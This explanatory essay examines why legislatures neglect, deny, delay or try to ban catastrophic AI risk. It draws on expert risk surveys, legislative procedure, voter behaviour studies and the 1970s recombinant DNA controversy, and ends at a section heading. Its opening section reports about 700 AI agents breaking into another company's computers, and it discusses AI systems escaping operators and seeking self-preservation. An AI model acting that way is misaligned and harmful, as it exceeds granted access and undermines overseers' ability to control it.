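# Why legislators ignore AI risk or try to suppress AI, and what that means for safety regulation

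## Catastrophic AI risk and the ways a legislature can respond to it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or enables mass death, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a lasting loss of human control. The subject has reached legislatures in the United States, Britain and the European Union, and politicians have reacted very differently. Within a few days of each other in mid-September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that AI companies "can self-regulate", and President Donald Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was meanwhile preparing a bill to ban superintelligence. He announced it before releasing its full text, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can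 Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026).

All three were responding to warnings from people who build or study AI systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had just resigned, accusing Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI of racing to build systems they cannot fully control. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

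### What the risk covers and how large experts think it is

Loss of control begins when people give an AI system a goal and let it choose the steps, which may include running code, sending messages or negotiating a contract. Developers call such a system an agent. An agent may take a dangerous or illegal step to reach its goal. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026 about 700 agents inside OpenAI broke into another company's computers to solve a problem. Nobody died, but the fear is that far more capable agents with more responsibility will do something similar that people cannot stop or undo.

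Misuse involves a person who uses AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. A system that escapes its operators could use the same abilities without any such person. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, told the BBC that AI will be able to design "very nasty viruses", biological and digital, and he was describing what a system might do by itself (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)). The difference matters to lawmakers because criminal law already covers terrorists, but when a system escapes its operators, the only obvious party to deter is the company that built it.

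Nobody has measured how likely any of this is, because there are no past cases to count, so researchers have asked experts to guess. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026; Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers that a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) gave in May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a Delphi study in which 272 experts gave judgments over three rounds in late 2025.

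| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (Portfolio) | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| The same AI experts | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
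| Delphi panel (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | Catastrophic outcomes, such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks, under business as usual |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the events being estimated, shown in the second column. The same people gave a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people and a 2% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity, and those estimates are compatible. The Delphi figures are harder to reconcile with the rest. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring by 2030, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 85%. The risks surely overlap, and the panel's list includes unemployment and environmental harm, which many people would not count as an AI catastrophe. Even so, the panel looks much more alarmed than the forecasters.

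Differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement about AI risk. Superforecasters' and domain experts' estimates of existential risk differ by roughly a factor of ten, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). But both groups think serious harm is more likely than not, and the median superforecaster's estimate for the 50-death event, 70%, was slightly higher than the median expert's. Individual estimates of existential risk vary even more. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, puts it below 1%.

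The AI Impacts figure, which politicians and journalists quote most, deserves some suspicion. Only about 10% of invited researchers replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% for the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered, so either opinion has changed quickly or the figure is unreliable. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics of the 2023 round who argue that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Hinton called 10% not unreasonable and added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

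People with similar training disagree widely about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to rate nine statements and to say how well they knew various technical concepts. The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive for self-preservation as its capabilities grew.

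Respondents in the "tool" cluster also knew less about AI safety research. Only 21% of the whole sample were at least fairly familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with quite different goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the literature. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated is 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and it could just as easily arise because people who are already worried about AI read more about its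 risks. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship. Field also had participants read one of four short passages on AI, three of which were warnings about technology, and their opinions hardly changed.

People can think a risk is exaggerated and still take it seriously. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample held both views.

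*Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the arguments of LeCun and Yampolskiy and finds that they disagree about how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures, not about values, since both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects gradual improvement, with countermeasures along the way, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and modifying themselves. These are factual questions about the future, and a legislator can find an eminent expert to support almost any position on them.

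### The terms that laws use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws need a more precise test, usually a compute threshold, which limits the law to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, commonly 10^25 or ten times that, 10^26. A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but it may not know what a model can do until long afterwards. However, computation is only a proxy for capability. As methods improve, developers get the same performance from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold begins to miss models that its drafters would have wanted to cover.

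Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability in most cognitive tasks, but bills define it differently. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the summary of the Sanders bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, the ban would also apply to a system that only equals human performance.

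### Five responses

Neglect means taking no position and no action. It leaves little trace and is therefore hard to document, but Roll Call offers a small instance: on 15 September 2026, with the warnings still in the headlines, Republican senators held a policy lunch at which, several of them said, they did not discuss AI regulation in depth. (One lunch proves little, of course, and some of those senators had views that they gave to reporters the same day.)

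Denial means claiming that the risk is not real or is greatly exaggerated. Trump's "hoax" claim is the clearest example. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* quotes his earlier complaint about people "bringing up things that won't happen". Delay means accepting the concern but postponing binding rules or relying on voluntary measures. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but proposed letting the industry first work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress might write some of the results into law.

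Suppression bans or halts a technology or an input it needs. The bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Safety regulation allows the technology on binding conditions such as tests, audits, incident reports or liability. For example, the bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of powerful frontier models to build in a "kill switch".

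These responses sometimes overlap. The Sanders bill would combine a pause with safety regulation, since companies could deploy advanced systems after the pause if the government had approved them. A strict safety law can also amount to a ban if it sets a condition no developer can meet, or to delay if its duties are repeatedly postponed.

It makes more sense to classify acts and statements than people, because a politician can move between categories. Johnson went from delay to denial and back to delay in a little over two weeks. On 13 September he spoke of the need to make models safe but told Congress to resist an "emergency moratorium" on AI development, and he wanted solutions without Congress in the lead (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. By 29 September he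 was hoping that any guardrails would be voluntary (Political Wire, 2026, *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’*).

The claim is that legislatures tend to neglect or deny AI risk, delay acting on it, or try to suppress AI, and seldom pass safety regulation. It does not hold for every legislature, since several American states have passed AI laws, but it may still hold as a tendency. Evidence against it would be a legislature that enacts binding conditions on frontier models to prevent catastrophe and keeps them in force when the industry objects. That evidence would be stronger if the legislature acted before a disaster forced it to. Bills that have only been introduced do not count, and neither do companies' promises. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes one such promise, a voluntary accord that AI executives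 signed with Trump in September 2026.

The opposite danger is that the claim becomes too easy to confirm. Most bills in the US Congress fail whatever their subject, so the failure of an AI bill is weak evidence of anything peculiar to AI. Stronger evidence comes from leaders blocking a measure that has the votes to pass, or from legislators stating their reasons. Labels such as "denial" and "delay" don't imply that legislators are wrong, because if LeCun is correct, denial is accurate and delay is prudent.

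### How a bill becomes law

A bill introduced in either chamber of the US Congress goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on it. Most bills never get one. In the House, the majority party's leaders then choose which bills reach the floor, where passage takes a simple majority. In the Senate, any member can prolong debate, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 senators, so most bills need votes from both parties. A special budget procedure avoids the 60-vote requirement but covers only taxes, spending and debt. Both chambers must pass the same text, which the President then signs or vetoes; two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption, and Congress can also write a bill that displaces state rules outright. The bipartisan bill by Representatives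 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require developers of large frontier models to publish safety frameworks and would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Some Democrats and safety advocates who might otherwise have backed the bill have withheld support because of the preemption.

A bill faces fewer obstacles at Westminster, but the government largely controls which bills advance. It normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and the rules of the House give government business priority on most days. Ministers set out their programme in the King's Speech at the opening of each session and decide which bills get time. A bill goes through a debate on principle, a committee stage and further votes in the Commons, then in the House of Lords, before receiving royal assent, which is a formality. The Lords can amend a bill and delay most bills for about a year, but they usually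 cannot stop one that the Commons insists on. Members outside the government can introduce bills, though few pass unless ministers at least tolerate them. A British government can therefore pass an AI law fairly quickly if it wants one, or delay without having to win a vote.

In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has almost all the power to propose laws. The European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states sit, can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may decline. Once the Commission has proposed a law, Parliament and the Council each amend the text and must agree on a single version, which their negotiators usually settle in closed meetings with the Commission. The Council decides most matters by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65%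 of the EU's population. If the law is a regulation, it then applies directly in every member state. Amending or postponing it normally requires a new Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the Council, so duties already in the law take effect on schedule unless all three institutions act in time.

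## Why legislators neglect some risks and overreact to others

Most explanations of political neglect assume that politicians want to be re-elected and so do what voters reward. Nobody can check how voters would treat a legislator who had prevented an AI catastrophe, but there are decades of data on how they respond to politicians' handling of floods, storms and fires.

### Voters and prevention

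Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of natural disaster damage and federal spending in about 3,100 American counties. They separated spending on relief after a disaster from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. Their regressions compare each county with itself across elections and subtract national swings, so lasting differences between counties (such as wealth, exposure to hurricanes, or a habit of voting Republican) do not explain the results.

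Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's share of the county vote, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet a dollar spent on preparedness prevented an estimated $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. These figures are rough. The standard error of the underlying estimate implies a range of under $2 to about $13 for the $7 figure, and the next dollar would probably prevent less damage than the average one. But even the bottom of that range exceeds the dollar spent. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government nevertheless spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

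Voters' response to spending depended on who received the money. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris. Whether they would reward preparedness money paid to individuals is hard to tell, because only 0.4% of preparedness money took that form. The tests do not support the explanation that voters have short memories, since spending in the year before an election earned about as much credit as spending over the previous three years. Confusion about whom to thank does not explain the pattern either, since voters gave no credit even for preparedness projects that a president had started and finished within a single term.

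On this account, AI safety rules are at a disadvantage because everyone shares their benefit, nobody receives a cheque, and nobody can point to the disaster that did not happen. The study concerns presidents, so the result may not apply to legislators. Healy and Malhotra ran similar regressions for senators and again found that the effect of preparedness was close to zero, but the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

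A disaster can make voters value prevention for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control with 64% of the vote, and the measure's supporters cited Katrina on the ballot. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The later figure counts only first choices, which explains some of the fall but surely not all of it.

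### Catastrophes without precedents

Floods happen often enough for people to learn from them. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, considered risks too rare for that in his article "The Tragedy of the Uncommons" (2016) and in a lecture that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summarised under the same title. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by depleting it. Societies sometimes solve that problem after suffering from it, but they cannot learn that way from a catastrophe that happens once or never. Wiener thinks this inability to learn, more than uncertainty itself, justifies acting in advance.

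Wiener attributes the neglect to psychology and to law. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a danger without precedent seems unlikely. Their concern also fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims, which he calls mass numbing. The legal cause is underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit normally makes companies careful, but it is weaker for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no courts left to hear the case.

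Past averages are also a poor guide to catastrophic risks. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) points out that these risks tend to have fat-tailed distributions, meaning that a single extreme event can be far worse than anything before it. A government that plans for a typical bad year will be unprepared for such an event.

But rarity cannot be the whole explanation. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, yet in 2005 the US Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across. The search cost little, and no industry stood to lose from it.

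In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a small group or are spread over a large one. When a law would impose costs on a few companies and benefit everybody a little, the companies know what is at stake and organise against it, while most of the beneficiaries hardly notice. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such a law usually needs someone to rouse the public, often by exposing a scandal or exploiting a crisis. Ralph Nader roused the public over car safety in the 1960s, and Congress regulated the car industry in 1966.

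Rules for frontier models fit this pattern closely because a handful of developers would bear most of the direct cost, and the AI industry has spent money on lobbying and elections. Under Wilson's theory, such rules can still pass, but they need an advocate and a suitable opportunity.

### Tabarrok's case against AI regulation

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, goes further in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) and predicts that governments will ignore existential risk, because nearly all of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election. He cites public debt and climate change as precedents. Governments also have strong reasons to develop AI for their armed forces. Regulation might therefore slow civilian AI without restricting AI's most dangerous uses, much as states restricted nuclear power but still built nuclear weapons.

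Tabarrok also expects other interests to take over any safety laws that pass. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which makes US agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. He says it now obstructs solar and wind farms, while oil and gas projects have exemptions. Legislators can misunderstand warnings even before a law passes. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

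Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied that advocates of regulation know it often misfires and support it because they expect an unregulated race to end worse. He favoured particular measures, such as making companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, rather than more AI regulation in general. Richard Ngo, another commenter, distrusted this reasoning. He thought rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people might cause a catastrophe, through totalitarian government or because states proved worse than companies at making AI systems safe.

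A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone would trust companies with the long term when they care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that the price of an asset reflects its future earnings. A retiring farmer does not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the sale price of the farm.

The analogy fails for catastrophic risk. A farmer who exhausts the soil reduces his own wealth, but a catastrophe mostly harms people who own no shares in the company that caused it, and the company's value cannot fall below zero. Tabarrok concedes that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, but asks whether governments can be relied on to improve them.

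Tabarrok's prediction that governments will ignore the risk is also too strong. By his own account, the environmental laws of the 1970s did not clearly serve any existing government interest and constrained the federal government itself, so activists have at least once overcome the incentives he describes. In another reply, Seth Herd noted that officials have children and grandchildren, and that few of them had yet understood the argument about extinction. Tabarrok's evidence about what later happened to environmental law is more worrying for supporters of AI safety rules, because it applies even if those rules pass.

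### Denial and organised doubt

A legislator who stands to lose by acting has a motive to believe that action is unnecessary, and industries can supply reasons to believe it. From the 1950s, tobacco companies disputed the link between smoking and cancer. Fossil fuel companies later funded groups that stressed the uncertainties of climate science, even though Exxon's own scientists had confirmed its basic findings. Such campaigns can work without persuading anyone that a product is safe, because a legislator can defend waiting for more research as long as the question seems open.

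In 2018, Seth Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether the same thing could happen with AI. According to the institute's summary, *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, he found some political use of scepticism about superintelligence, but much less than of scepticism about climate change. Some AI researchers appeared to play the subject down to protect their field's reputation and funding, and companies showed only hints of the tobacco strategy. Baum thought the strategy could work very well if companies did adopt it. No experiment can settle how a system that nobody has built would behave, whereas physicists can demonstrate in a laboratory that carbon dioxide traps heat.

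One objection is that sincere sceptics are not a lobby. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023) described AI as one more step in the long spread of mathematics and data through modern life, with scientists still doing the essential work behind discoveries credited to machines. Whether or not it has aged well, this is a factual argument and should be answered with evidence. Tobacco executives disputed findings that their own researchers accepted, whereas AI experts disagree with one another, as surveys of extinction risk show. A politician who repeats a sceptic's view may therefore believe it. Showing that denial is political would take further evidence, such as internal documents, payments, or a speaker whose opinion changes with his interests.

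Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of superintelligence also serves political purposes, and that governments have concentrated on speculative future systems as a result. That may be true, but a claim's political usefulness is only weak evidence about whether it is correct.

### Two climate laws, one passed

Britain and the United States had the same climate science in 2008 and 2009, but only Britain's legislature passed a major climate law. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with only a handful of MPs voting against it. The act required an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2050, and created five-year carbon budgets and an independent committee to advise on them. In June 2009 the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. The Senate never voted on it. Its Democratic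 leaders gave up in July 2010 because they could not find 60 votes.

Organised doubt was part of the difference. In the United States it had reached one of the two main parties, whereas in Britain David Cameron's Conservatives were competing with the Labour government to look green. The two measures also differed in when their costs would appear. The British act set targets and left later governments to decide who would pay for them. The American bill put a price on emissions, and people in coal states could see how it would affect them. Joe Manchin fired a rifle at a copy of the bill in a television advertisement for his 2010 Senate campaign in West Virginia. The Senate's 60-vote rule, which has no equivalent in the House of Commons, also mattered. Because the two cases differ in at least three ways, nobody can tell how much organised doubt contributed.

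The British act fits poorly with Tabarrok's prediction. Britain then produced around 2% of the world's emissions, so most of the benefit of its cuts would go to foreigners and to people not yet born. Legislators passed the act anyway, perhaps because nobody had to pay immediately. Their agreement did not last, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act.

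### How neglect turns into overreaction

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what happens to a neglected risk after a disaster. He describes "focusing events", which are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest that worse may come, and become known to the public and officials at about the same time. Because the news reaches both groups together, the people who normally keep a subject off the agenda have no time to prepare, which weakens them. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress over liability for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

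A disaster alone is often not enough to produce sustained policy-making. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more of it than hurricanes did, and he connected this with the scientists and engineers who were ready to press for earthquake safety, since hurricanes had no comparable group. After an event draws attention to a risk, legislators tend to take up proposals that already exist.

Attention to a risk can also grow far beyond the event that started it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) calls this process an availability cascade. People with little information of their own infer from other people's alarm that a danger is real. Some who doubt it keep quiet or join in because they do not want to seem callous. The more people talk about the danger, the more easily it comes to mind, and so the more likely it seems. The paper uses the term "availability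 entrepreneurs" for the activists, companies or officials who try to start a cascade.

Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste by 1953. A school and houses were later built around it. In 1978 local newspapers reported that residents feared for their health. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door to organise protests and eventually appeared on national television. The state's health commissioner and President Jimmy Carter both declared emergencies. Governor Hugh Carey, in a close re-election contest, agreed to relocate 239 families at the state's expense. Anyone who questioned the evidence risked being accused of joining a cover-up. By 1980, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites, and Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion to spend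 over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

Kuran and Sunstein consider this an expensive mistake, because follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. But they chose a case that suits their argument, and they admit in a footnote that a vivid example exploits readers' reliance on easily remembered cases. The lack of proven harm also doesn't prove that the residents were safe. The Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting a waste law before the panic began, which fits Birkland's account. The case also shows that a cascade can end in safety regulation, since the law that passed dealt with cleanup and how to pay for it, and did not ban the chemical industry.

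The same process can produce neglect. If people who warn about a danger look like fanatics, others who privately agree will say nothing, and the danger will seem even less credible. Kuran and Sunstein give global warming as a hypothetical example. The same facts and psychology can so lead one society to panic and another to silence, depending on which reports arrive first. Kuran and Sunstein also recognise that a campaign may be the only way to overcome public apathy about a real problem.

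Political scientist Moshe Maor defines policy overreaction as policy that burdens society without offsetting benefits, and underreaction as a response to a growing risk that is too slow, too small or missing. By that standard, a ban on superintelligence would be an overreaction if LeCun is right about the risk, but might be reasonable if Yampolskiy is. A ban is also not necessarily the cautious choice. Sunstein (2005) observes in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* that there are risks on all sides, so no policy can be precautionary about all of them. Halting AI development, for example, would also halt any medical or safety research that depended on it.

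### Too early or too late

A legislature that wants to avoid both errors has to choose when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that there may be no good time. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Nobody could have written good rules on exhaust fumes or city traffic then, and by the time anyone could, people had rebuilt cities around cars.

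Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this favours rules that generate information, such as incident reporting and testing requirements, and rules that a regulator can update without a new statute. His argument also gives legislators a respectable reason to delay, since they can always say they do not know enough yet. The dilemma is less useful for catastrophic risks because it assumes that society survives the harm.

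### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how these incentives interact. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, compulsory audits would halve that chance, and a legislator faces re-election every two years. Without audits, the chance of a catastrophe before the next election is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. With audits, it is 1 − 0.995², or about 1%. The audits therefore prevent a catastrophe in about one term out of a hundred, and even in that term voters see only that no catastrophe happened.

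Assume also that the legislator would lose 20 percentage points of the vote after a catastrophe, and that opponents of the audits can take away 1 point immediately. The expected benefit of the audits to the legislator is 0.99% of 20 points, or about 0.2 points, so supporting them leads to a net loss of about 0.8 points. The legislator would gain from supporting the audits only if a catastrophe would take away more than 100 points, which is impossible. Yet if the catastrophe would kill a million people, the audits would save almost 10,000 lives in expectation during those two years.

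Legislators neglect this risk in large part because their terms are short. Over 20 years, audits would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 18.2% to 9.5%. If a legislator expected to be held responsible for the whole period, and opponents of audits penalized them only once, supporting audits would gain them 1.7 points and lose them 1.

Suppose an incident frightens voters but leaves the real risk unchanged. Voters want a response, and a legislator gets 5 points if all of them notice it. If 80% notice a ban and 20% notice audits, the ban earns 4 points and the audits earn 1. To keep safety out of the comparison, assume the ban halves the risk, as the audits do. Assume also that the ban's opponents fight twice as hard as the audits' opponents.

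| Policy and timing | Blame avoided | Credit for responding | Cost imposed by opponents | Net effect on the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, before the incident | +0.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Ban, before the incident | +0.2 | 0 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Audits, after the incident | +0.2 | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Ban, after the incident | +0.2 | +4 | −2 | +2.2 |

Before the incident, the legislator does best by doing nothing. Afterwards, the ban is a much better choice for the legislator than the audits, although it protects people no better. Its advantage comes entirely from visibility. Voters can understand a ban from a headline on the day of the vote, while audits need definitions, inspectors and several years, and mainly produce reports that few people read.

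The audits become the better choice if opponents can take more than 4 points from anyone who supports a ban. But a legislator may avoid that loss by introducing a ban that has no chance of passing. Doing so still earns some of the credit, and opponents have little reason to spend money on defeating the bill. On these assumptions, a frightening incident should lead to more proposed bans than enacted ones.

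The assumption that voters don't see prevention may also be wrong in some cases. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government invested heavily in airport security, a form of inspection that passengers see every time they fly. Healy and Malhotra mention it as prevention that voters notice. Advocates of audits might therefore do better with a public certificate or a named inspector than with a confidential report.

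The calculation leaves out legislators' own convictions. Some would give up 0.8 points to save 10,000 lives, and some would refuse to vote for a ban they think is wrong, however many points it would gain them. The calculation also treats the legislator as acting alone. One vote out of several hundred seldom changes the outcome, so members gain or lose mostly from the positions they take. Parties affect those positions, because a member in a safe seat may worry more about a primary election than about the general public, and a party leader can reward loyalty with promotion.

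No single committee in Congress has jurisdiction over AI, which falls partly under the committees for commerce, science, the judiciary and the armed services. A member who is convinced that AI is dangerous but sits on the agriculture committee can make speeches and introduce bills, but cannot bring one to a committee vote.

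## Recombinant DNA research in the 1970s

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from unrelated species, and some of them warned that they might create a new disease. Nobody had fallen ill, but by the end of 1977 one city had halted part of the research for several months and members of Congress had introduced a dozen bills to regulate it.

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting out a piece of DNA with an enzyme and joining it to a carrier such as a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid copies it as it multiplies. Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object that tumour genes might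 end up in gut bacteria. Berg held off because he could not be sure that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used a plasmid to make *E. coli* resistant to the antibiotic tetracycline.

### The scientists' pause and the containment scheme

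In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The group admitted that it was worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and called for an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the pause.

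The meeting brought about 150 scientists to the Asilomar Conference Center in California in February 1975. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the controversy, reconstructed it from tapes and interviews. Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared strict recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". On the third evening, a law professor explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents and how the secretary of labor might write their rules. The scientists became more determined to reach their own agreement. The next day, only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement. Two of them, Cohen and James Watson, had signed the 1974 letter.

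Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work needed only the habits of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing coats and not eating at the bench. Low-risk work added restricted access and cabinets to catch airborne droplets. Moderate-risk work also needed a laboratory with lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flowed inward. High-risk work required airlocks, showers and treatment of all waste. The two upper levels also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria and DNA carriers that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory.

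A researcher who wanted to cut up a monkey's DNA and copy random fragments in bacteria needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host. Nobody knew what the fragments contained, and DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was more likely than frog DNA to contain a virus that could infect people. The rules became looser once the researcher had fully characterised a fragment. Copying random fragments of frog DNA required only a low-risk laboratory and the safest host available. Researchers had to postpone some experiments altogether, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

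NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference and issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. These graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. *DNA and the Congressional Prerogatives* (English, 1978) quotes a guess by Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who helped draft the guidelines, that if 1,000 researchers worked 300 days each, 30 billion organisms would escape each year from P1 laboratories and 30,000 from P3 laboratories. With an EK2 strain, about 300 of the organisms from P1 laboratories would have survived each year, and one from P3 laboratories would have survived roughly every 3,300 years.

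The calculation depends on people following the rules. English cites a writer who spent 95 days in a recombinant DNA laboratory and found that half the researchers followed the guidelines fastidiously while others seemed to care little. When asked what containment level his experiment required, a visiting doctoral student replied, "Damned if I know." The guidelines were also not a statute, so NIH could withdraw grants from researchers who broke them but had no grants to withdraw from a company that paid for its own work.

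### Cambridge halts the research, then regulates it

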